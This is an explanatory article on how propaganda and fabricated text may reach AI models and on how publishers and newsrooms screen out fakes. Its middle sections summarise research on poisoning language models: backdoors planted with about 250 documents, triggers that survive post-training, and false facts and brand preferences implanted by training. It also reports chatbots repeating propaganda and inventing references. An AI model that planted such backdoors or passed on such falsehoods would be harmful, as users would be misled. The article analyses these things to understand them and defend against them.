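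Some lurid claims still appear in chatbots' answers. The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under American and EU sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine uses dead soldiers in meat products. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, puts the number of answers at 3,000. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers could have served the propagandists' interests, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI said the study used one of its older models, which it had since retired and had never offered in ChatGPT.

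An ordinary user's chance of seeing propaganda depends not only on these percentages but also on how often people ask such questions, which only the companies can measure. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare".

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

All these audits tested models that could search the web, so they can't show whether a model learned anything from Pravda in training.

In *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab looked for evidence that AI models had been trained on the Pravda websites, starting with Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. Ordinary news sites often do the same, so this is weak evidence that the Pravda site's operators intended to reach language models.

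Forty thousand pages is a tiny part of the archive. A single monthly crawl collects about two billion pages, so even if all the Pravda articles were in one crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. A developer's filters would probably remove most of them too. Olmo 3's developers kept about one web document in 80, and at that rate only 500 of the 40,000 pages would remain. The true number could be much higher or lower, because filters treat news articles differently from other pages. Even 500 pages might be a large share of the text on a subject that few others write about.

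Far more Russian state news enters training corpora directly than through the Pravda websites. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered public corpus, for state media websites and found 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets. That is about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in the unfiltered archive. The comparison is rough, because FineWeb can include the same page from several crawls.

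Their work also suggests that data voids may be growing in training corpora. Government-controlled outlets accounted for about 60% of English pages from state media (which here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC) until mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers from copying their sites, which most controlled outlets did not do. The 93% figure depends partly on how they classified each outlet, but using classifications from 2022 still gives 82%.

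### What Llama could complete

DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised particular texts. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not post-trained, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original. A long match is good evidence that the text was in the training corpus, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce several sentences by chance.

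| Text | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the whole text, word for word |
| Articles from RRN, a site in the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text in the ones DFRLab checked | No match |
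| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | The full text | Almost the whole text, word for word |

The Glassbridge articles were missing because those pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The press releases were ordinary text, so the crawler could copy them.

DFRLab takes the RRN result to mean that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. That is true, but the test is weak evidence for it. Models memorise only a small part of their training text word for word, so Llama may have trained on RRN articles without being able to recite them. The two figures are also not comparable, because 17 is the number of copies of one RT article and 10,000 is the number of pages from the whole RRN site. Models memorise repeated text much more easily, and other websites may have copied the RT article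 too.

A match also doesn't show that a model treats the article as true. A base model will complete a well-known hoax as readily as a well-known debunking. To find out whether the RT article affected Llama's answers about laboratories in Ukraine, researchers would have to ask it about them, and preferably compare its answers with those of a copy trained without the article.

The test could not show whether any model had learned from Pravda. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Common Crawl had only 37 pages from the English site 11 months later. DFRLab acknowledges this limit but expects the newer pages to "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents compromised a model, but that tested a much narrower effect than getting a model to repeat a news story as true.

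Some developers remove the pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model for European languages whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They justified the extra filtering partly by citing the network's 3.6 million articles in 2024 and NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated its stories about a third of the time.

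## How much planted text changes a trained model

DFRLab could not compare Llama with a copy trained without the RT article. Researchers who train their own models can make this comparison by planting text in one model's corpus and leaving it out of another's. Training is expensive, so most of these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

### 250 documents and a backdoor

The 250-document experiment that DFRLab cited comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and tried to install a *backdoor* in each one, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. In this case, the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger.

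The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models need more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus. They considered the backdoor to work if perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

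Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest's. Researchers had described the danger as a percentage of the training data, and an earlier experiment had used 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. That backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on ordinary text. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive post-training.

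### Why a false claim is harder to plant

The result is weak evidence that 250 articles can make a model repeat a false claim. A backdoor's trigger appears only in the planted documents, so the model learns what follows the trigger from those documents alone. When a false claim is about a familiar subject, the corpus also contains other text on that subject, which may contradict the claim. If 250 articles make the claim and 10,000 contradict it, the planted articles are 2.4% of the total, and a model that reproduced those proportions would give the false version in about one of every 41 answers.

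Teaching a model a false claim about a drug is also harder than teaching it to produce gibberish. The model has to repeat the claim in response to differently worded questions. The claim may also conflict with what the model has learned about the disease and about similar drugs, while gibberish doesn't have to agree with anything else it has learned.

Some fabricated material is more like a trigger, though, because no other text contradicts it. In April 2024 no page contradicted the bixonimania posts, and until Waugh investigated Dr Eleni Nicolaou, probably none said that she didn't exist. A model could learn from the planted articles alone that she was an art therapist, even if her advice about sunlight didn't change its answers on sunlight. An experiment with gibberish can't show how many articles that would take.

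### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider adds to someone else's web page would reach a training corpus. They simulated the additions on copies of pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on real websites.

| Step | Share that passes | Share of all attempts remaining |
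|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The added text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page survives the corpus filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The estimate is the product of the three rates:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 740 would therefore succeed, so getting 250 documents into a corpus would take roughly 186,000 attempts. The filters did not reject pages with planted text much more often than pages with their original comments, of which 7.2% passed the same step.

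The true rate may well be lower. In a larger count of pages with comment sections, only 84,429 of 372,883 accepted comments from people without an account. If attempts succeeded only on those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that don't show up in a saved page. The filters were Olmo 3's, and another developer's filters might let through more or less text.

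Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. This comparison makes comments look more powerful than they are. To plant text in 0.13% of the crawled pages, somebody would have to try to plant it on every page in the crawl. The planted passages also averaged about 37 words, whereas a Wikipedia document is a whole article. Developers may also train on Wikipedia several times, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

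In a 2023 study of the same danger, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. Wikipedia accounts for between six and seven million documents in Dolma 3, so even 1% of them would be far more than 250. But Carlini's team did not follow the altered text through extraction and filtering, which Graf and colleagues later set out to do.

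### Planted preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues also trained models to measure the effect of planted text once it is in the corpus. The passages favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers then checked which sentence a model gave a higher probability to in pairs that differed only in which company they favoured. Models trained without the passages gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the promoted company 51–57% of the time, which is close to an even split.

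The table shows how many percentage points the planted passages added. The low dose was 0.001% of the training text and the high dose was 0.1%.

| Parameters | Low dose, before post-training | High dose, before post-training | Low dose, after post-training | High dose, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
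| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

These figures are for one of three styles of planted passage. Across all three, the high dose moved the models by 17 to 21 points before post-training.

Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the high dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model ended up less than 3 points from its clean counterpart. A dose ten times smaller left it 3.3 points away, and the test used only 20 pairs of sentences for each pair of companies, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

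It isn't clear why post-training worked better on larger models. The post-training data consisted of examples of helpful and safe conversation, with no planted text. These examples may have taught the larger models to answer comparisons more evenly. Or the preference may remain in the weights but no longer show in a chat format, in which case later training might bring it back.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a behaviour linked to a trigger. The behaviour survived post-training more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, probably again because of a lack of competition. Ordinary post-training examples don't include the trigger, so they don't train the model to drop the behaviour linked to it. Post-training may therefore weaken a planted opinion about aircraft makers but leave a backdoor working.

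### From small models and brands to large models and facts

A preference between two car makers is easy to shift because neither answer is correct and the untouched model has almost no preference to overcome. A false claim about a capital city would have to overcome a strong preference for the correct answer. Even at the high dose, the models still preferred the other company in more than a quarter of the comparisons. A model that assigns a slightly higher probability to "Citroën is better" may also never recommend a Citroën to anyone who asks for advice.

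Model size is a bigger problem. At the low dose, the effect before post-training rose from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. At the high dose, the effect after post-training mostly fell as model size increased. Commercial models can be hundreds of times larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and extending either trend that far would be a guess. Souly and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only for backdoors.

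The Apertus models provide material for a larger test. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this pair of open models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. Their data includes synthetic text added for research on poisoning. Because the corpus and several intermediate versions of the models are public, outsiders can look for the effects of that text without paying for the training.

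### When the number matters and when the share does

Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered, while Graf and colleagues set their doses as shares of the training text. Those shares can be converted to counts, because each model trained on about 40 fragments of text per parameter. A share of 0.001% was therefore about 26,000 planted fragments for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

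| Parameters | Planted share | Planted fragments | Shift before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, although their shares of the training data differed tenfold. The other sizes mostly fit this pattern. This resembles the result for backdoors, but it isn't conclusive, because a larger model may learn more from each passage and so make up for the lower share.

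The conversion also allows a rough comparison between planting a backdoor and shifting an opinion. The 250 backdoor documents contained about 420,000 fragments, enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably write gibberish. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 520,000 fragments in favour of one company raised the model's preference for it by 11 points when measured before post-training and by about 2 points when measured afterwards.

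*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical account that helps explain when each measure applies. It replaces the language model with a much simpler learner that has P separate things to learn from D examples. Each example concerns one of those things, and a share ε of the examples is planted. On average, each thing has (1 − ε)D/P ordinary examples and εD/P planted ones.

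Suppose a learner has a million things to learn from two million examples, of which 2,000 (0.1%) are planted. Each thing has about two ordinary examples, and the planted ones affect nearly 2,000 different things. The learner gets those things badly wrong because they have too little ordinary data to outweigh the planted examples, but everything else is unaffected. Each additional planted example spoils about one more thing, so the damage depends on the number planted.

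With ten billion examples, the same learner has about 10,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones for each thing, and the planted ones make every answer slightly wrong. Adding ordinary data about something dilutes the planted data about it, so the effect here depends on the planted share of the data.

The theory also includes a cap, τ, on how much any one example can count. A low cap wastes information from rare but useful examples, while a high one gives planted examples more influence. The best cap depends on a number q, which is larger when extreme examples are rarer in the ordinary data. For q = 2, the two cases compare as follows:

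| | Little ordinary data | Ample ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from planted data at a fixed cap | proportional to ετ² | proportional to (ετ)² |
| Total damage with the best cap | proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) = √ε | proportional to ε^(2−2/q) = ε |
| Effect of cutting the planted share 100-fold, with the best cap | damage falls 10-fold | damage falls 100-fold |

Here "damage" means the loss in overall accuracy on ordinary data. Halder and colleagues did not study backdoors or false beliefs, so applying their result to either is an interpretation. They also say that the link to real language models rests on assumptions that nobody has yet established. Still, the interpretation fits the evidence fairly well. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case of scarce data, because it has no ordinary examples at all. A real corpus probably covers some subjects much more than others, with plenty of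 text about the capital of France and very little about a laboratory in Armenia.

Experiments with *fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, complicate this picture. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to install a backdoor, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that both the number and the share of planted examples mattered. With 100,000 ordinary examples, an 8-billion-parameter model learned a trigger-linked behaviour from 500 planted examples but not from 400. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on 15,000 planted examples did not learn it. A higher share can therefore have less effect, which would not be expected if the result depended simply on the number of planted examples or on how diluted they were.

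### Experiments with false facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false statements directly. They took existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements about 52 facts. The false versions included Marseille as the capital of France and the tiger as the fastest animal.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that matched the planted falsehood |
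|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

When half the statements were false, the models gave the false answer only about a third of the time, presumably because the true answers had appeared many times in their original pretraining. But the new training text consisted entirely of statements about these facts, so each fact came up far more often than it would in a general corpus. When every statement was false, the models' answers began to shift after only about 100,000 fragments.

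Common, concrete facts changed more than specialised ones. Simple dilution does not easily explain this, because a common fact should have had more true text behind it. Perhaps earlier text protects a fact less once training has moved on to new material. If so, regularly updating a model on new web pages would be riskier than the size of the original corpus suggests.

A model can also repeat a falsehood without using it in other tasks. For *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false capitals for 12 countries, presenting each one 128 times. An 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma then preferred the false capital in all 12 direct comparisons. In a guessing game about the same capitals, Llama used the false answer on 3 of 300 boards and the correct one on 272, while Gemma used the false answer on 26 and the correct one on 205. Each model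 was trained only once, so the difference between Llama and Gemma may not mean much, but both showed a large gap between the comparisons and the game. Testing with only direct questions could greatly overstate how far a planted fact has spread.

Planted facts do affect other tasks when a model trains on much more planted text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 40,000 documents about a single false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 facts and tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

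One model was trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers then asked it to write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would use the higher temperature. In other tests, they told models that they had just been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Plausible falsehoods generally persisted, but those that contradicted basic knowledge did so less reliably. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

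Even a model with 70 billion parameters can absorb a false fact. But this experiment used 40,000 planted documents, 160 times as many as the backdoor experiment, and they made up half the documents in the training set. The model was also trained on them after post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the false facts would have survived post-training.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used 10,000 documents to plant each false fact in an 8-billion-parameter model. As a side effect, the models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, which included famous fictions such as Hogwarts and names made up for the test. Planting one falsehood in such a concentrated way apparently made them more likely to accept others. It is unknown whether a few thousand pages scattered through a web corpus would have the same effect.

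Neither 10,000 nor 40,000 is a minimum, because both groups were developing tools for safety research, wanted the false fact to take hold and had no reason to keep the number low. All four experiments with false facts also started from models that were already trained, so they don't give a figure for false facts that is comparable with the 250 documents. Getting one would require planting different numbers of articles in a corpus, training a model on it from the beginning and then putting the model through normal post-training.

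*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* warns of attacks through fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on an outside contractor's data should take this warning seriously. It applies much less to fabricated articles on the web, because their publishers can't choose what a developer uses for fine-tuning.

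## Checking people, papers and quotations before publication

Removing a false claim from a trained model may require retraining it, whereas an editor can stop one by not publishing it. Journals and newspapers now use many kinds of check to do this. Most work well in a single careful investigation, but a publisher that receives thousands of submissions a month needs checks that still work at that scale. Four questions help to judge whether a check will:

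- What does it cost to check one more paper or person, including the time that staff spend following up warnings?
- How often does it miss a fake, and how often does it flag something genuine?
- What would a forger have to spend to fake whatever the check looks for?
- How quickly can forgers change their methods once they know about it?

A search for tortured phrases, for example, costs almost nothing per paper, but a mill can defeat it with better paraphrasing software.

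### How many warnings are right

Suppose a publisher screens 100,000 papers with hypothetical software that catches 90% of paper-mill papers and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. How far an editor can trust a flag depends on the *base rate*, the share of all papers checked that are fraudulent.

| | 2% of papers are fake | 14% of papers are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake papers | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Fake papers flagged | 1,800 | 12,600 |
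| Genuine papers flagged | 4,900 | 4,300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 75% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but when fakes are rare, the 5% of genuine papers it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of fake papers it catches. If 2% of papers are fake, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of genuine papers for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

Both base rates are related to real estimates. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies makes detection software, thinks paper mills produced up to 2% of the scientific works published in 2022, according to GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*. The 14% is about one in seven, which Wiley says is the largest share of submissions its tool flags, but that share includes false alarms. At the assumed error rates, if a tool flagged one in seven submissions, about 11% of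 submissions would be fake and 69% of the flags would be correct.

The base rate also differs between journals. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers, which GIJN cites, found that 2% to 46% looked suspect, depending on the journal. If a publisher uses one threshold everywhere, most warnings could therefore be false at its cleanest journals but correct at its worst.

### Shared screening by publishers

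Hindawi could see its reviewers' files but not other publishers' manuscripts. The publishers' trade association STM launched the Integrity Hub in 2022 to address this. The Hub combines 20 screening tools from different suppliers and can detect a manuscript sent to several publishers at once.

STM (2026) reports that more than 50 publishers use the Hub to screen 200,000 papers a month and intercept about 1,000 suspected mill submissions. An earlier STM page gave the same number of interceptions when the Hub screened 125,000 papers a month. Unless rounding hides a rise in interceptions, the rate has fallen from 0.8% to 0.5%. The newer members may receive fewer mill papers, or mills may have learned to avoid the Hub's tools. If 2% of the 200,000 papers were fake, publishers would be catching at most a quarter of the fakes.

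Wiley's own tool flagged 10–13% of manuscripts in a pilot, according to The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024). The tool has six components. One compares a manuscript with known mill papers, another looks for tortured phrases and similar oddities, and a third looks for irregular publishing patterns among the authors (NISO, 2024). Wiley's flags are far more common than the Hub's interceptions, probably because a flag only starts an inquiry.

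Those inquiries account for much of the cost. Hindawi used at least two assessors per paper in 2023. If each assessor needed an hour per paper, the 6,700 flags in the 2% example would take 13,400 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. Some publishers' integrity teams have grown from a handful of staff to more than 100, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026). The integrity team at Taylor & Francis received 175 ethics cases in 2019, none of which concerned paper mills. In 2023 it received almost 4,000, half of which concerned paper mills.

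Some clues are harder to fake than others. A paper mill can reword a paragraph in seconds, but it can't easily change where its customers have published before and with whom. Clear Skies' software looks for connections between the results of individual checks, much as banks do to detect fraud. Chemistry World reports that this is partly meant to reduce false alarms.

The companies keep the details of their tools secret so that paper mills can't design papers to pass. This probably slows the mills' adaptation, but it also means that outsiders can't easily measure the tools' error rates, and an honest author whose paper is flagged may not know what to explain.

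### Fraudulent writing and altered images

In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) tested whether software can recognise fraud from an article's style. He collected 800 papers that journals had retracted for fraud, such as invented data or manipulated images. He matched each with an unretracted paper from the same journal and year, nearly always on the same topic.

The fraudulent papers contained more jargon, vaguer wording and fewer adjectives. Markowitz suggests that people describing an experiment that never happened have fewer details to draw on. Contrary to his expectation, the fraudulent papers were also easier to read. He then tried several ways of telling the two groups apart, including these:

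| What the software counted | Fraudulent papers caught | Genuine papers wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five signs of obscure writing | 66.9% | 45.6% | 60.6% |
| 109 categories of word | 76.3% | 31.5% | 72.4% |
| Common words and two-word phrases | 77.4% | 26.1% | 75.6% |

Half the papers in this test were fraudulent. If 2% of 100,000 papers were fraudulent, the best method would flag about 27,000, and only 6% of those would actually be fraudulent. If 14% were fraudulent, a third of the flagged papers would be. Markowitz himself concludes that these methods are too inaccurate to identify future fraud.

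Language tests could still add to other evidence. In Goldman's terms, a flag from the best method has a likelihood ratio of about three, compared with 18 for the imaginary screen. At the 2% base rate, a flag from that screen raises the probability of fraud to 27%, and a second flag from the language test would raise it to about 52%. This holds only if the two tests react to unrelated features. If both react to vague prose, the second flag adds little. The same caution applies to combining flags from the Hub's 20 tools.

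A forger could also ask a chatbot to add adjectives and concrete details, with almost no effort. Markowitz's sample contains only discovered fraud, so more careful forgers may already write differently.

Large totals from text screening need similar care. Lacsina's *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* reports on a tool that found signs of paper mills in 250,000 studies. The actual number of fakes could be much smaller, or larger if the tool misses many.

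Images can provide stronger evidence than style. In *THEMIS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 AI models that can read images detect scientific fraud. Of their 4,054 questions, 152 came from real cases in retracted papers and the rest from images and captions they had altered themselves. The models had to recognise combined pictures, copied regions, AI-generated material and text that contradicted a figure.

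The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an overall score of 56.15%. In one task, it had to name the changes somebody had made to a duplicated image, such as rotating or rescaling it. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed changes and wrongly named ones, fell from 38% for one change to 17% for three. Anyone with photo-editing software can make three changes almost as easily as one. A model could notice that two images match and still name the changes incorrectly, so the 17% score doesn't mean that GPT-5 missed 83% of duplicates. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.

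Publishers more often use specialised software for this. Wiley has added one such product, Imagetwin, to a submission system that more than 1,500 journals use. Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange* explains that editors and integrity specialists investigate the images it flags. Searching for duplicates works best against paper mills that reuse pictures, as in the clusters that Richardson, Hong and colleagues found. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match, so wider use of duplicate searches gives mills a reason to switch to AI images.

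### Checking that references exist

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, began studying invented references after one nearly got into his own work. He had asked a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but a journal editor found one that didn't exist. The chatbot had added it during the revisions.

His team then checked more than 125 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. He told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机*, 2026) that invented references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 by early 2026. In one paper on a surgical subject, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with invented references.

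False alarms were the main technical problem. If software wrongly flagged one real reference in 1,000, it would produce about 125,000 false alarms, whereas the audit found only thousands of suspected fakes. Topaz's team added several stages of checking, including human review, and reached 91% accuracy. If that means 91% of the final flags were right, about one in 11 was wrong.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a much higher total, conservatively estimating that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 nonexistent references. The two totals aren't directly comparable because Yin's audit also covered three preprint archives and used different methods. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of such references.

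Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe how a check can work:

1. Search for the title in four indexes: PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
2. Keep any result whose title is at least 90% similar, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
3. Have a person confirm that it is the same paper.
4. See whether the reference's DOI or PubMed number leads to that paper.
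5. Compare the journal, year and authors.

The researchers used this procedure on 24,518 references and refusals from language models working without web search. The models invented the paper in 55.4% of cases overall, and in 35.3% of cases for models released in 2026. Another 30.9% of the responses passed the first four steps, so a check that stopped at the DOI would have accepted them, but more than half of these had at least one wrong detail, usually invented co-authors after a correct first author.

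Existence checks also flag some real work, such as a local health report that no index includes. Searching several indexes reduces these false alarms. OpenAlex alone helped Topaz and colleagues recover 548 real works from outside biomedicine.

Checking that cited papers exist takes less work per item than most checks, but it is easy to beat deliberately. References to the bixonimania preprint or to the fake papers on Zenodo would have passed, because those papers were online. A paper mill can also run the same searches before submitting and remove any invented references while keeping the invented data. The check is better at catching careless use of chatbots than planned fraud, but it is still worth doing because an honest author can correct a bad reference in minutes.

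### One person with many names

Many journals ask authors for an ORCID, a free identification number that separates a researcher's publications from those of others with the same name. Anyone with an email address can register, so a number alone shows only that somebody opened an account. But a university can add a confirmed job or degree to the record.

A university email address is harder to get, because the university has normally checked who its staff are. But the block of Ma'anshan University addresses in one Hindawi special issue suggests that mills can buy them. A mill's typical customer also passes both checks, because he or she is a real doctor with a real post who has bought a place in the author list.

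John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why identity checks need an outside authority. He considered a network of computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. A computer can accept a new one after testing it directly, or after computers it has already accepted confirm the new one's identity.

In a direct test, each newcomer might have to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Someone with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as at least ρ participants, rounded down. If the tests take place at different times, that person can pass as any number of participants, because the same machine can solve the puzzles one after another.

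Vouching has a similar weakness. If q existing members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with q accepted false identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one actor can always pass as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordinated testing. This is called a Sybil attack, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

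Journals and newspapers aren't computer networks, so the result applies to them only by analogy. An editor might recognise the same face on a second call, for instance. But Hindawi's fake reviewers gained a kind of vouching by entering databases that other publishers relied on. Wikipedia, which has no such authority, can use CheckUser only after the accounts exist.

A university or passport office can serve as the identity-certifying authority that Douceur describes, but a passport doesn't show that its holder did the research or knows the subject.

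### Calls and lists in newsrooms

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published a news article about heartbeats and the brain that an impostor had written under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British journalist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) reports that the editors and the people interviewed had communicated with the impostor only by email. Editors at other magazines had told the real Williams about suspicious pitches, and she posted a warning on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw her post in September, and the journal removed the article.

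The article was accurate, and real researchers had answered the impostor's questions, so checking every quotation with its source would not have exposed the deception. That check helps catch a different problem, an invented quotation from a real professor. It takes one email per person. A forger can't easily pass it if the editor finds the professor's address independently, but if the writer supplies the address, the forger can answer the email.

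Newsrooms have several ways to check the person instead:

| Check | Cost to the newsroom | How a fake can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or video call | Several minutes per person, plus arranging a time | Hire somebody to play the part, or use a face filter |
| Message through a second channel | A minute or two, plus waiting | Set up the other account in advance |
| Form asking for qualifications | Very little, until somebody verifies the answers | Invent a degree or copy a real person's |
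| List of known fakes | Seconds | Choose another name |
| List of trusted agencies | Seconds, once the list exists | Find a trusted agency that doesn't check its clients |
| AI-text detector | Seconds | Edit the text until it passes |

In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) says he was told that *Science* now requires a video call with every journalist. Some editors ask callers to touch their face, which can disrupt a filter, but several people told him that newer filters can cope with this. He and his colleagues plan to check identities through a second channel, such as LinkedIn or WhatsApp. This should work well against impostors, since the real Williams could say that she had sent no pitch, but it works less well against invented people, as the WhatsApp reply in Barbara Santini's name showed.

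Agreeing to a video call doesn't prove that a writer is genuine either. An editor at The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, asked for a video call with a writer he was almost certain was a fraud, and the writer agreed. Questions about the subject can be more revealing. Editors at the science magazine Undark insisted on speaking to someone who had sent an elaborate pitch about American military recruitment in the 1960s, and reached a young woman who didn't know the material in her own pitch.

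Some expert networks, which charge investors for conversations with specialists, are also adding identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars, according to *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026). These firms can spread the cost over paid consultations, while a newspaper usually earns nothing extra for verifying an expert it quotes.

Press Gazette recommends verifying sources, preferably by phone. Reporters need to call only the experts they intend to quote, so the number of calls depends on how many stories they write, not on how many emails they receive, even though one PR firm it quotes boasts of sending tens of millions a month. A reporter with ten stories to write in a day, making one ten-minute call for each, would still spend more than an hour and a half on the phone.

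Public registers can replace some of these calls. In Britain, "art therapist" is a protected title, and anyone can search the regulator's list of people who may use it. But gardeners don't need to register, and neither does someone who calls herself just a "psychologist", as Santini did. A forger can also use a name from the register, so a reporter should contact the person through an employer or practice.

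Lists of known fakes can be evaded, and according to Communicate magazine (2026), senders of dubious press releases already change their details to avoid blocks. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Daily Express, was instead compiling a directory of trusted PR agencies and considering blocking emails from other domains, PRWeek reports. An agency's reputation takes longer to replace than a name, but trusted intermediaries can fail too, as when PeaceVoice distributed a column by an invented American.

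### What AI detectors can tell an editor

The press response service Qwoted combines human vetting with software, including the AI detector Pangram. Shelby Bridges of Qwoted reports more than 15 violations a day and another 50 would-be clients whom the service bars from signing up (Waugh, 2026, *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content*). She finds it easiest to spot people who comment far outside their field, such as a supposed cleaner who had also given advice on human resources.

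Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four AI-writing detectors and found that Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on their test texts, even on most passages of under 50 words. It also still worked on AI writing that had been altered by tools designed to disguise it. The other detectors were less consistent. However, a review summarised by infoDOCKET (2025) concluded that AI detectors and error-checking tools were not yet reliable enough for academic assessment.

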